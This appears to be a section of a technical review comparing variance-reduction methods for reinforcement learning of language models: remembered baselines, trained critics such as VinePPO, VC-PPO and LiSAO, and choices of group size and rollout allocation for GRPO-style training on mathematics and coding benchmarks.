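Brantley and colleagues report favourable results on mathematics. They trained Qwen2.5 models on MATH. The accuracies below are plain averages over four benchmarks, and the hours for A\*-PO include the initial sampling.

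| Model | PPO, hours | GRPO, hours | A\*-PO, hours | PPO, accuracy | GRPO, accuracy | A\*-PO, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 10.8 | 15.0 | 6.9 | 32.4 | 33.5 | 33.6 |
| 3B | 13.6 | 18.3 | 8.8 | 37.8 | 38.6 | 38.9 |
| 7B | 20.5 | 20.2 | 11.0 | 48.7 | 49.1 | 50.3 |

GRPO drew only two answers per prompt in this comparison. By the K − 1 rule, two answers with a group baseline have the same noise as one answer to the same prompt with an exact baseline. We would therefore expect roughly what happened, which is that A\*-PO reached similar accuracy in about half the time. The result is little guide to how A\*-PO would compare with groups of eight. On the 7-billion-parameter model, A\*-PO's peak memory was 77% of capacity, against 78% for GRPO and 93% for PPO.

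*LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) keeps the regression loss but goes back to groups, which it uses to estimate the value during training.

### One baseline for the whole batch

*REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) stores nothing about individual prompts. With one answer per prompt, it subtracts the batch average and divides by the batch standard deviation. This needs no initial samples and works even if no prompt repeats.

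In one experiment, researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with a reward model on 20,000 varied prompts. On a chat benchmark, REINFORCE++ scored 46.7 with one answer per prompt, GRPO scored 46.8 with four, and RLOO scored 44.6 with four. If each method went through the prompts equally often, REINFORCE++ nearly matched GRPO with a quarter as many answers.

A shared baseline ignores differences in prompt difficulty, which matters more in mathematics, where pass rates can range from 0 to 1. In Xu and Ding's training run, the tracker removed nearly half of the variance in the raw rewards, so a batch-wide baseline would have left advantages with almost twice the variance. Accuracy dropped sharply when they removed the tracker but kept batch-wide normalisation, which in effect tested the main idea of REINFORCE++ with K = 1.

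Hu and colleagues recommend a different version for complex tasks, which subtracts the group mean before normalising across the batch. It averaged 24.1% on mathematics with Python tools, compared with 22.6% for GRPO and 21.9% for PPO. *Shrinking the Variance* compared 2, 4 and 8 answers per prompt on GSM8K and likewise found that RLOO and GRPO did best with eight, where the prompt's own average becomes accurate.

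### Starting from one sample and no baseline

In *Demystifying Design Choices of Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Xie, Hu and colleagues (2026) started with a simpler setup than any of these methods. Each update used 32 prompts with one answer each, and the raw reward of 0 or 1 replaced the advantage. Wrong answers then contribute nothing apart from the KL penalty, and the policy learns to repeat its correct answers. They call this a contextual bandit, a problem in which a learner sees a situation, takes one action and observes its reward.

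They then added a group baseline by generating seven more answers per prompt, but still trained on only the first. Finally, they trained on all the answers, in groups of up to 64. The table gives accuracy on test problems.

| Model and data | Before training | One answer, raw reward | One answer, group baseline | 64 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B, GSM8K | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| Llama 1B, GSM8K | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
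| OLMo 1B, GSM8K | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 0.5B, MATH | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Llama 1B, MATH | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| OLMo 1B, MATH | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.23 |

The baseline added 0.04 on average, and going from one training answer to 64 added another 0.08. Xie and colleagues conclude that the advantage function isn't a central concern. But the large gains from raw reward on GSM8K may be misleading. A model that solves 22% of MATH's competition problems and none of GSM8K's school problems is probably giving answers in the wrong format, which almost any training signal can easily correct. On MATH, the baseline accounts for a larger share of the total improvement.

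One experiment compared ways of dividing 256 answers per update among prompts. Using 32 prompts with eight answers each gave test accuracy 0.01 to 0.16 higher than using 256 prompts with one answer each. This is weaker evidence against single samples if all runs made the same number of passes through the data, because the run with 256 prompts per update would then have made only an eighth as many updates as the run with 32.

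Another of their experiments used something close to a remembered baseline. For each prompt, they combined one new answer with seven stored rewards from earlier visits, and trained only on the new answer. This matched the accuracy of using eight new answers for all six pairs of model and dataset, while generating an eighth as many. That is hard to reconcile with their other results, where Qwen reached 0.48 on GSM8K with seven fresh rewards as the baseline and one training answer, but 0.56 with eight training answers. Stored rewards should not make a better baseline than fresh ones, so something else probably differed between the runs, such as the number of updates.

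### Later tests of SPO

Ruan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SPO++*, reran SPO on Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters and found a flaw in its normalisation. SPO centres the advantages to average zero over answers, but its loss averages over tokens, which gives long answers more weight. If a 100-token answer has an advantage of +1 and a 300-token answer has −1, the average over tokens is −0.5.

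Centring over tokens instead raised their measure of early learning by 10.7 points on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. A version that kept the original normalisation but fixed ρ at 0.875 and made two other changes did not differ clearly from SPO. Forgetting may therefore not need to adapt to KL divergence.

These experiments suited a remembered baseline well. The ALFWorld runs used 6,400 attempts on 128 tasks, about 50 per task, and began with an estimate for every task. Ruan and colleagues compared their method only with SPO, not with GRPO. *Skip-Connected Policy Optimization for Implicit Advantage* (2026) uses SPO's tracker as one component and starts it from a default value instead of initial samples, so it doesn't test SPO as a whole.

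Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) report a less favourable result in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics with Python tools, using 128 answers per update. One run drew a single answer per prompt and used the mean of the last eight rewards on that prompt as its baseline.

| Method | K | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
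|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | n/a | 80.4 | 53.3 |
| Mean of the last eight rewards | 1 | 79.8 | 55.3 |
| GRPO with stricter clipping | 8 | 93.5 | 70.8 |
| Trained critic | 1 | 97.3 | 74.8 |

The remembered baseline left the model about where it started, while GRPO improved it by 13 to 18 points. The run with a critic succeeded with one answer per prompt, which suggests that the remembered baseline was the weak point.

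The failure may have occurred because each problem was sampled too rarely. With 128 prompts per update and 16,000 problems, each problem would come up once every 125 updates, so a run of 1,000 updates would only just fill a memory of eight rewards. Hou and colleagues' simple average also lacks SPO's forgetting and prompt selection. They say that SPO itself does worse than their method, but their results tables contain no SPO run.

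## The case for keeping a trained value network

A remembered baseline failed in experiments by Hou and colleagues, but supporters of critics give two reasons why a critic might succeed. First, a critic predicts the chance of success at every token, whereas a group of answers provides only one number per prompt, so a critic can in principle locate where an answer went wrong. Second, a critic takes the prompt as input, so it can make a prediction for a problem the policy has never attempted.

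### How a critic divides credit within an answer

Generalized Advantage Estimation (GAE), PPO's rule for computing advantages, starts from V(s_t), the critic's prediction just before the policy writes token t. It computes how much each token changed the prediction, then adds up the changes from that token onward, with weights that shrink by a factor λ per token:

$$\delta_t=r_t+V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t),\qquad \hat A_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}\lambda^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

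Here r_t is zero except at the last token, where it is the reward for the answer and no further prediction is added.

Suppose the policy solves a problem half the time. In one four-step answer, it sets up an equation, finds a useful substitution, drops a minus sign, and copies out the wrong result, for a reward of 0. In the table, each step counts as one token and the critic is assumed to be exact.

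| Step | Chance of success before | Chance after | Large group | Critic, λ = 1 | Critic, λ = 0.5 | Critic, λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equation | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.01 | +0.1 |
| Substitution | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.5 | −0.6 | −0.18 | +0.2 |
| Lost minus sign | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.75 | −0.7 |
| Wrong result | 0.1 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

With λ = 0, the substitution gets a positive advantage even though the answer failed. With λ = 1, it gets a larger penalty than a group would give it. But 80% of the answers that continue from this point succeed, and the substitution gets +0.4 in those at this setting, so its average advantage is +0.2. A group also gives it a positive advantage on average. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Li2SAO*, prove that with an exact critic the expected gradient is the same at every λ. The critic reduces noise, so the policy can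 learn from one answer what would otherwise take many.

A rough calculation, under assumptions like those behind the K − 1 rule, shows how much a critic could reduce the noise. Suppose an answer has T tokens with the same mean squared score f, and the reward has variance s². With an exact baseline for the prompt, the advantage at every token has the full variance s², so the noise from one answer is about T·f·s². With an exact critic and λ = 1, the advantage at each token has only the variance that remains when the policy writes that token. If that variance shrinks steadily to zero over the answer, the noise halves, as it would if K doubled. With λ = 0, the changes δ are uncorrelated and their variances sum to s², so the noise drops to f·s².

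Even an exact critic can't be expected to reduce within-prompt noise T-fold. Most tokens are nearly forced, so they have small scores and barely change the chance of success. It makes more sense for T to count the real decisions in an answer rather than its tokens. If there are 20 decisions, one answer with a perfect critic could have as little within-prompt noise as 20 answers with a perfect prompt-level baseline.

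Real critics make errors, however. If e_t is the critic's error at token t, Bai and colleagues show that the advantage changes by

$$-e_t+(1-\lambda)\sum_{j>t}\lambda^{\,j-t-1}e_j$$

The first term adds no bias on average because the critic makes that prediction before the policy chooses token t, as with any other baseline. The later errors can depend on the chosen token, in which case they act as false rewards. At λ = 1 these later errors have no weight, so a bad critic adds noise but no bias. A lower λ can remove much more noise, but only if the critic is accurate about unfinished answers.

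### How well standard critics rank partial solutions

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) tested the value network's accuracy in *VinePPO*. They trained DeepSeekMath (7 billion parameters) and RhoMath (1.1 billion) on MATH and GSM8K. To estimate the true chance of success at a given step of a solution, they generated 256 continuations from that step and counted the correct ones.

For the larger model on MATH, the share of PPO's value predictions within 0.05 of the true value started low and rose to only 65%. The errors grew toward the end of a solution. Kazemnejad and colleagues also sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether the critic gave the best one the highest value. For most of training, it did little better than chance.

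The critic's explained variance, the share of the variation in rewards that its predictions account for, was between 0.7 and 0.9, so it didn't look undertrained by the usual measure. But a critic can do well on this measure by learning which problems are hard, which a group baseline already captures, without learning to choose between two continuations of the same solution.

VinePPO replaces the critic with more sampling. It generates nine continuations from each step of a training answer, uses their average reward as the value of that step, and computes advantages from the changes in value. A ten-step answer requires about 90 continuations. VinePPO still reached PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the time PPO took on the smaller model and two thirds on the larger one. It also beat GRPO and RLOO. All four methods trained on 64 prompts per update and eight answers per prompt, so PPO had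 a critic in addition to the same number of answers as the other methods.

This is good evidence that it helps to know where an answer went wrong, but it doesn't clearly support keeping a critic, because the better estimates came from extra samples. PPO worked best at λ = 1, as it had for Ahmadian and colleagues. The error formula predicts this for a critic that can't rank partial solutions.

### Training the critic before the policy

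Critics may fail because of how developers train them. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to write long solutions to competition problems. With ordinary PPO, its answers became much shorter and it scored only 5.6% on AIME 2024.

They blame two common practices. One is to initialize the critic from a reward model, which is trained to score only finished answers and tends to give unfinished text a low score. The critic's predictions therefore rise as an answer grows, which gives early tokens spurious positive advantages and favours short answers. The other is to use λ = 0.95 when computing the critic's training targets. The weight of the final reward then shrinks by 5% with each token back from the end, to 0.6% at 100 tokens, so the critic gets almost no signal about the early part of a long answer.

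VC-PPO first trains the critic on answers from the frozen starting policy. It then uses λ = 1 for the critic's targets and a separate λ for the policy's advantages. The table shows accuracy on AIME 2024 with a context limit of 8,000 tokens.

| Method | λ for the policy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.95 | 5.6 |
| GRPO | n/a | 35.8 |
| VC-PPO | 0.90 | 34.3 |
| VC-PPO | 0.95 | 41.3 |
| VC-PPO | 0.99 | 41.9 |
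| VC-PPO | 1.00 | 29.4 |

VC-PPO did worse than GRPO at λ = 1, where the critic serves only as a baseline, but better at 0.95 and 0.99, where most tokens in a long answer get nearly all their credit from the critic's predictions. At λ = 0.99, the final reward has a weight of about 0.00004 for a token a thousand places earlier. This suggests that the critic had learned something useful about partial answers. Kazemnejad and colleagues found the opposite effect of λ. Better critic training is a plausible reason for the difference, though VC-PPO's answers were also much longer, which makes noise reduction more valuable.

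With a 16,000-token limit, VC-PPO scored 48.8% and GRPO 38.9%. The gap may overstate the critic's advantage, because DeepSeek had reported 47.0% for GRPO under comparable settings with different training data. VC-PPO and GRPO scored within a point of each other on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and on Codeforces programming problems. Yuan and colleagues don't report the number of samples per prompt or the compute for either method, so the comparison doesn't show whether the critic can replace samples.

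VC-PPO also adds settings to tune. In an early comparison, training the critic for 100 steps beforehand led to an AIME score of 30.1%, against 20.6% with 50 steps and 25.1% with 150. The best λ for the policy probably depends on answer length as well. VAPO, a follow-up method with several of the same authors, sets it automatically for an answer of l tokens:

$$\lambda=1-\frac{1}{\alpha l}$$

Hou and colleagues and Bai and colleagues both use α = 1.5, which gives the final reward a weight of about 0.51 at the first token, regardless of the answer's length.

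### One answer with a critic against eight without

Hou and colleagues tested whether a critic can replace a group of answers to the same prompt when the total number of answers is fixed. GRPO divided the 128 answers in each update among 16 prompts, while their method used 128 prompts with one answer each. Some runs used strict clipping, which ignores any token whose probability has changed too far in either direction since the policy generated it.

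| Run | Clipping | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Standard | 84.2 | 54.8 |
| GRPO | Strict | 93.5 | 70.8 |
| VAPO | Standard | 91.3 | 69.0 |
| Single answers, strict clipping as the only change | Strict | 94.2 | 71.5 |
| Full method, critic updated once per batch | Strict | 95.0 | 69.8 |
| Full method, all critic weights trained | Strict | 90.6 | 74.5 |
| Full method | Strict | 97.3 | 74.8 |

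Both runs with standard clipping collapsed, GRPO after about 160 updates and VAPO after about 90. Strict clipping made a larger difference than the critic did. It raised GRPO's AIME score by 9.3 points, while the full method scored 3.8 points above GRPO with strict clipping, a difference of about one problem out of 30.

The run that added only strict clipping scored 0.7 points above GRPO on both benchmarks. A critic with one answer per prompt thus roughly matched GRPO with eight, and any further gain came from training the critic better. The full method updates the critic twice for each policy update and freezes the critic's attention layers, which relate tokens to one another, because training them made its gradients unstable.

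These results support the objection that critics lag behind the policy. With only one critic update per batch, accuracy on BeyondAIME fell by five points, and the critic's explained variance was lower after about 400 updates. The size of the gain is still somewhat uncertain. Training all the critic's weights lowered accuracy by 6.7 points on AIME but only 0.3 on BeyondAIME, so runs may differ by several points by chance.

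On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bug fixes in real software, the full method solved 29.8% of problems, compared with 27.0% for GRPO with strict clipping. Hou and colleagues also report using the method to train GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters. However, equal batches don't mean equal compute, because their critic needed extensive training beforehand. They describe a poorly initialised critic as a major bottleneck.

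LiSAO, a simplified version by Bai and colleagues, removes that preparation. It starts the critic as a copy of the policy and gives it only ten updates before the policy starts to change. After those ten updates, the critic's explained variance was about −3 on mathematics without tools and −5 on mathematics with Python, much worse than predicting the average value everywhere.

They then developed Li²SAO, which starts with eight answers per prompt and switches to one when the critic is ready. At first, the policy uses group-based advantages while the critic learns to predict each reward minus the group mean. The critic therefore can't reduce its loss just by learning which prompts are hard, which addresses the weakness that Kazemnejad and colleagues found. An additional loss trains it to rank correct answers above wrong ones. Training switches to single answers after the critic passes two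 accuracy tests for ten updates in a row, but both tests use finished answers and don't measure the accuracy of its predictions partway through.

All runs trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on eight A800 GPUs for 500 updates, with 128 answers per update. The table gives average accuracy on AIME 2024, 2025 and 2026. GRPO's hours are for the faster of two ways of dividing the GPUs between generation and training.

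| Task | Method | Answers per prompt | Update 100 | Update 500 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | GRPO | 8 | 35.1 | 63.6 | 36.4 |
| Mathematics | LiSAO | 1 | 25.2 | 61.9 | 31.8 |
| Mathematics | Li²SAO | 8, then 1 | 42.5 | 67.0 | 28.9 |
| With Python | GRPO | 8 | 51.4 | 61.8 | 39.6 |
| With Python | LiSAO | 1 | 45.4 | 63.2 | 35.5 |
| With Python | Li²SAO | 8, then 1 | 52.2 | 64.6 | 33.1 |

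On plain mathematics, LiSAO started slowly and nearly caught up with GRPO, while with Python it finished slightly ahead. Bai and colleagues argue that a critic helps more when an answer contains several separate decisions, such as a plan and a series of tool calls, and that an ordinary solution has little internal structure to exploit. VinePPO's gains on plain mathematics are evidence against the second claim. It seems more likely that LiSAO's critic wasn't accurate enough to use that structure.

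Li²SAO had the highest final accuracy on both tasks, but the critic may not be the reason. Li²SAO didn't switch to one answer per prompt until update 142 on mathematics and update 137 with Python. At update 100, it already led GRPO by 7.4 points on mathematics, although both were still using group-based advantages with eight answers per prompt. The critic had not yet affected the policy, so this lead must come from Li²SAO's strict clipping or from chance. The final lead was smaller, at 3.4 points. GRPO with strict clipping would have been a better comparison.

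Bai and colleagues also trained two 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on software tasks, using 64 GPUs and 256 answers per update.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GSPO | LiSAO | Li²SAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General model | 21.6 | 24.6 | 25.8 | 25.4 | 27.2 |
| Coding model | 49.2 | 52.8 | 53.6 | 53.2 | 54.2 |

These are the percentages of SWE-bench Verified's 500 problems that each model solved. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that applies clipping to whole answers. Li²SAO solved seven more problems than GSPO on the general model and three more on the coding model, too few to establish a real difference. LiSAO's results do suggest that one answer per prompt with a critic can match eight without one, even if the critic starts out poorly trained.

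### Prompts that appear only once

In the comparisons so far, the trainer could choose how often to sample each prompt. A deployed system that learns from its users may get feedback on only one answer to each request, so it can't compare a group of answers, and a per-prompt memory is useless. Hou and colleagues simulated this with a writing task in which the preferred style changed twice during training. They compared their critic with a baseline that averaged the last 128 rewards across all prompts. Both runs recovered after each change, but the run with the critic recovered faster and reached higher rewards.

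That average is a weak comparison because it ignores the prompt and still includes rewards from before the change. A shorter window would have adapted sooner. The experiment shows that a critic can keep up with a changing reward, but it doesn't test how well a critic predicts success on unfamiliar and difficult problems.

### What control tasks add

Critics have a longer record in control problems, where a program learns to move a simulated body or machine. *Learning Without Critics?* (de Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues, 2025) compared PPO with several critic-free methods on five such tasks, with ten runs per setting. PPO did clearly better on all of them except CartPole, a short task in which the program balances a pole on a moving cart.

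Without a critic, subtracting the group mean, subtracting a random number with matching statistics and using no baseline gave similar results. The comparison with PPO doesn't isolate the critic's effect, because PPO updated the policy every 128 time steps while the other methods waited for whole episodes. But in further tests of PPO, using the critic to estimate future rewards was essential on HalfCheetah, a running task whose episodes never end early.

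De Oliveira and colleagues also tested GRPO with group sizes from 8 to 64 or more episodes, and groups of eight usually did best. This doesn't support using eight answers per prompt in language models, because they grouped episodes from parallel simulations, each with its own starting state. The group mean therefore averaged over unrelated situations, much like a baseline for a whole batch. Answers to the same prompt share a starting point, so adding more of them gives a better estimate of that prompt's expected reward.

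Larger groups also meant fewer updates for the same amount of experience, but small groups mostly kept their advantage after equal numbers of updates. The researchers suspect that larger groups did worse because they mixed more unrelated episodes.

The case for critics may not transfer directly from control problems to language models. Unlike language models, control programs usually start by acting at random and may receive rewards throughout an episode. De Oliveira and colleagues suggest that these differences help explain why methods without a critic work for language models. Long tasks with many tool calls are closer to control problems, and LiSAO did relatively better when the model could use Python.

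### Smaller critics

A critic can be smaller than the policy. Kazemnejad and colleagues put the memory for a 7-billion-parameter critic and its optimiser at 112 gigabytes. That is 16 bytes per parameter, so a 1-billion-parameter critic would need about 16 gigabytes. The policy and critic can also share most of their layers, as in SAPO, a recent method for training agents with one answer per prompt.

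Kazemnejad, Hou, Bai and their colleagues all used critics that started from the same kind of model as the policy, so their results don't show how much accuracy a smaller critic would lose. A small critic may be good enough to estimate how hard a prompt is, but finding the mistake in a long solution is harder. Even the full-size critic in the VinePPO experiments could barely rank five possible next steps.

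## When every sample for a prompt gets the same reward

RLOO and GRPO learn nothing from a group of K answers that all get the same reward, because every answer's advantage is zero. A critic can still give those answers nonzero advantages. By the end of Xu and Ding's GRPO run, more than 80% of groups had identical rewards.

Larger groups are less likely to have the same reward for every sample. This is only a limited argument for them, because a trainer can also discard uniform groups or move samples to prompts whose answers are likely to get different rewards.

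### How often groups are uniform

With independent answers and rewards of 0 or 1, all K answers are correct with probability p^K and all are wrong with probability (1 − p)^K. The chance of a uniform-reward group is therefore

$$u(p,K)=p^K+(1-p)^K$$

| Pass rate p | K = 2 | K = 4 | K = 8 | K = 16 | K = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 12.5% | 0.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 68% | 41% | 17% | 2.8% | under 0.1% |
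| 0.1 | 82% | 66% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 0.05 | 90% | 81% | 66% | 44% | 3.8% |
| 0.01 | 98% | 96% | 92% | 85% | 53% |

The formula gives the same value for p and 1 − p, so the row for 0.05 also applies to a prompt that the policy solves 95% of the time.

Small groups do badly on hard prompts because a group of eight usually contains no correct answer. Eight groups of eight contain as many correct answers on average as one group of 64. But if each answer has a 5% chance of being correct, an average of about 42 of the 64 answers fall in groups where every answer is wrong, so they contribute nothing to the gradient. In a single group of 64, those answers would help to show how wrong answers differ from correct ones.

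Large groups waste samples on solved prompts. If the policy always solves a prompt, neither a group of eight nor a group of 64 provides any learning signal, but the larger group takes eight times as many samples. Most of a large group can be wasted even when it contains both correct and incorrect answers. At a pass rate of 0.95, a group of 64 contains about 61 correct answers, and RLOO gives each an advantage of only about 0.05.

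*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems that Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. The table's last two columns convert the paper's percentages into what a trainer would get from 1,024 answers.

| K | Uniform groups | Mixed groups from 1,024 answers | Answers in mixed groups |
|---|---|---|---|
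| 4 | 59% | 105 | 420 |
| 8 | 44% | 72 | 573 |
| 16 | 32% | 44 | 696 |
| 32 | 23% | 25 | 788 |
| 64 | 17% | 13 | 850 |

Larger groups use more of the sampled answers but cover far fewer prompts. For RLOO, groups with identical rewards are no extra reason to raise K, because the K − 1 rule already accounts for them.

The 44% was calculated from one fixed model's pass rates, not measured in a training run. When Bay and Yearick drew eight of the 64 recorded attempts for each problem, 43% of the groups were uniform. They also go too far in saying that the 11.2% of problems with 64 identical results would give no training signal at any group size. A problem with a pass rate of 0.01 has a 53% chance of producing 64 identical results, but more attempts would eventually solve it.

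### A group-size law based on the pass rate

Bay and Yearick propose choosing K from the pass rate. GRPO's weight for a group with m correct and n wrong answers, √(mn)/K, rises on average toward √(p(1 − p)) as K grows. They define a group's fidelity as the fraction of that limit it reaches on average. For large groups, fidelity is about 1 − 1/(8Kp(1 − p)), so coming within ε of the limit takes

$$K\gtrsim\frac{1}{8\,\varepsilon\,p(1-p)}$$

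By exact calculation, 95% fidelity requires 11 samples at a pass rate of 0.5, 36 at 0.1 and 69 at 0.05. The approximation gives 10, 28 and 53, which is too low for hard prompts. A group of eight samples gives 93% fidelity at a pass rate of 0.5 but only 54% at 0.05.

This law applies only because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. RLOO's average weight is p(1 − p) for any K ≥ 2, so its fidelity by the same definition is always 100%. Its mixed groups get updates just large enough to make up for the uniform ones. GRPO's normalisation prevents this, and the law gives the group size needed for the effect of that normalisation to stabilise.

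The law also doesn't show how best to allocate samples, because it doesn't account for what the policy could have learned from using the extra ones on different prompts. At a pass rate of 0.05, going from 8 samples to 69 multiplies GRPO's average update by about 1.8, but it takes 61 more answers, or 8.6 times as many in total.

To see whether the formulas hold during learning, Bay and Yearick simulated 6,000 prompts for 150 updates with K = 8. Each prompt had a policy with a single adjustable number that set its pass rate. The starting pass rates came from Big-Math. The share of uniform groups followed the formula almost exactly and rose toward 100% as the policies learned to solve their prompts. Among the hardest quarter of prompts, the mean pass rate reached 0.99 with GRPO and 0.88 with Dr. GRPO, the variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

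The close fit was almost guaranteed, because the simulation drew each reward independently from a known pass rate. The more informative result is that uniform groups accumulate as training succeeds. The simulation can't show whether this happens at the same speed in a language model, where prompts interfere with one another. The gap between GRPO and Dr. GRPO may also partly reflect step size, because GRPO divides by a standard deviation that is never above 1/2, which makes its updates at least twice as large at a given learning rate. Bay and Yearick name a full language model run as the next test.

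### Discarding the uniform groups

DAPO addresses this with dynamic sampling. It generates groups for more prompts than the update needs and discards the groups whose answers all got the same reward. If 44% of groups are discarded, filling a batch takes 1.8 times as many groups as GRPO generates.

Dynamic sampling discards groups in which every sample gets the same reward. These groups have no gradient, so removing them doesn't change the average direction of the update. A trainer that kept every group and divided the total gradient by the number of groups with mixed rewards would make the same update. Dynamic sampling therefore amounts to using a larger batch of prompts, and that batch grows as uniform groups become more common. It saves gradient computation, but the discarded samples still have to be generated.

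For a single prompt, the expected number of answers needed to get one mixed group in this way is K/(1 − p^K − (1 − p)^K), as Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prism-GRPO*, prove in work on robot control. The least a trainer could spend is the number of answers it takes to see both outcomes when it draws them one at a time. The first answer is correct with probability p, after which the wait for a wrong one averages 1/(1 − p). Otherwise, the wait for a correct one averages 1/p. In total,

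$$\mathbb E[T]=1+\frac{p}{1-p}+\frac{1-p}{p}=\frac{1}{p(1-p)}-1$$

| Pass rate | Stop when both outcomes appear | Discard groups of 8 | Discard groups of 16 | Discard groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 8 | 16 | 64 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 14 | 20 | 64 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 24 | 29 | 66 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 104 | 108 | 135 |

On very hard prompts, group size has little effect on the number of answers sampled, because most are drawn while waiting for one rare correct answer. Group size matters most on prompts of medium difficulty, where three answers are usually enough to include both a correct and an incorrect one, but a large group requires more anyway.

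Unlike the method in the first column, DAPO checks the rewards only after a whole group is complete. If all K rewards are the same, it throws away the answers and moves on to other prompts instead of trying the same one again. With groups of eight, a prompt with a pass rate of 0.01 gets through this filter only 8% of the time. A rule that stopped only at the first disagreement would keep sampling that prompt for much longer, and would never stop on an impossible one.

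That rule would also change the training signal, because the group size would depend on the rewards. Each group would end with exactly one correct answer or exactly one incorrect answer. RLOO's average weight would rise from 0.09 to 0.20 at a pass rate of 0.1, and from 0.25 to 0.39 at a pass rate of 0.5, so hard and easy prompts would gain influence relative to medium ones. The same problem affects any method in which a group's size depends on some of its rewards.

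Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts*, measured how many samples DAPO needed to reach a target accuracy, usually the best that GRPO reached. In six of eight settings, DAPO needed 1.2 to 2.6 times as many samples as GRPO, and in the other two it never reached the target. Their version of DAPO always sampled three times as many prompts as it trained on. This is more than necessary unless two thirds of the groups are uniform, so it probably discarded many mixed groups too. Even so, the results provide no evidence that filtering makes GRPO learn more from each sample.

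### Predicting which prompts need samples

A trainer could avoid some of this waste by choosing each prompt's group size in advance. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, do this with a method called VIP. Before training, a small text-encoding model turns each prompt into a vector, so that similar prompts have vectors close together. Each update then has four steps:

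1. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that lets results on one prompt inform predictions for similar ones, predicts the pass rate of every prompt in the batch.
2. VIP converts each prediction p̂ into an expected noise of p̂(1 − p̂)/(K − 1), up to a constant, and finds the group sizes that minimise the total for a fixed number of answers. Within set limits, K − 1 is proportional to √(p̂(1 − p̂)).
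3. It rounds these sizes down and gives the leftover samples, one by one, to the prompts where they reduce the noise most.
4. The policy generates the answers and makes an update. The new pass rates then correct the predictions, including those for prompts outside the batch.

Suppose four prompts share 32 samples. The table compares VIP's allocation with equal groups of eight.

| Predicted pass rate | VIP's K | Chance of a uniform group at K = 8 | Chance with VIP |
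|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 0.8% | 0.05% |
| 0.2 | 10 | 17% | 11% |
| 0.05 | 6 | 66% | 74% |
| 0.02 | 4 | 85% | 92% |

The total noise falls by 17%, but the expected number of uniform groups rises slightly, from 1.69 to 1.77. To minimise noise, VIP takes samples away from the hard prompts, where the model already has trouble producing a correct answer.

Nguyen and colleagues trained three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on 17,000 mathematics problems, with an average of 8 or 16 samples per prompt. Adding VIP to RLOO or Dr. GRPO raised average accuracy on AIME 2024 and 2025 in 19 of 24 comparisons, with a mean gain of about two points. The predictions and allocation added about 1% to training time.

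Some of VIP's gains are too large for noise reduction to explain. With an average of eight samples per prompt, VIP raised RLOO's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 3.4% to 9.7% for the smallest model. Doubling the samples without VIP reduces noise much more than VIP does, but gave 3.0%. Dr. GRPO scored 7.9% with eight samples, although its update differs from RLOO's only by a constant factor of 8/7 when groups are equal in size. The RLOO runs on this model may have gone badly, and results this erratic make a two-point average gain hard to interpret.

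### Looking at a few answers first

Three other methods base the allocation on fresh answers. *Where to Spend Rollouts* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces HORA, which samples every prompt eight times and then divides the remaining budget. Kim and colleagues' Pilot-Commit also starts with a trial group but then drops the least promising prompts. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (Moradi Kalarde, Toroghi and colleagues, 2026) introduces AdaRoll-GRPO, which chooses a prompt for each sample in turn.

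| Method | Basis for the decision | Prompts that gain samples | Prompts that lose samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIP | Past results on similar prompts | Pass rates near 0.5 | Very easy and very hard |
| HORA | Eight fresh answers | Mainly those with no correct answer yet | Partly and fully solved |
| Pilot-Commit | A fresh trial group | Pass rates from 0.125 to 0.75 | All others |
| AdaRoll-GRPO | Every result so far in this update | Those whose answers all agree | Those with mixed answers |

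HORA and AdaRoll-GRPO are designed to get a learning signal from the prompts to which VIP and Pilot-Commit give fewer samples. In its developers' main tests, each method did better than giving every prompt the same number of samples, but the tests didn't all measure the same thing.

HORA maximises the expected number of prompts that get at least one correct answer among their extra samples. It first assumes that every pass rate is equally likely, then updates this after the first eight answers. If all eight were wrong, the next sample has an estimated 10% chance of being correct, and the benefit of further samples falls slowly. If four were correct, the first extra sample adds 0.5 to the expected number of prompts with a correct extra answer, but the fourth adds only 0.06. In a run with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the 15% of prompts with no correct answer after eight attempts received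 58% of the extra samples. On average, each of these prompts got 104 more samples and ended with 3.6 correct answers.

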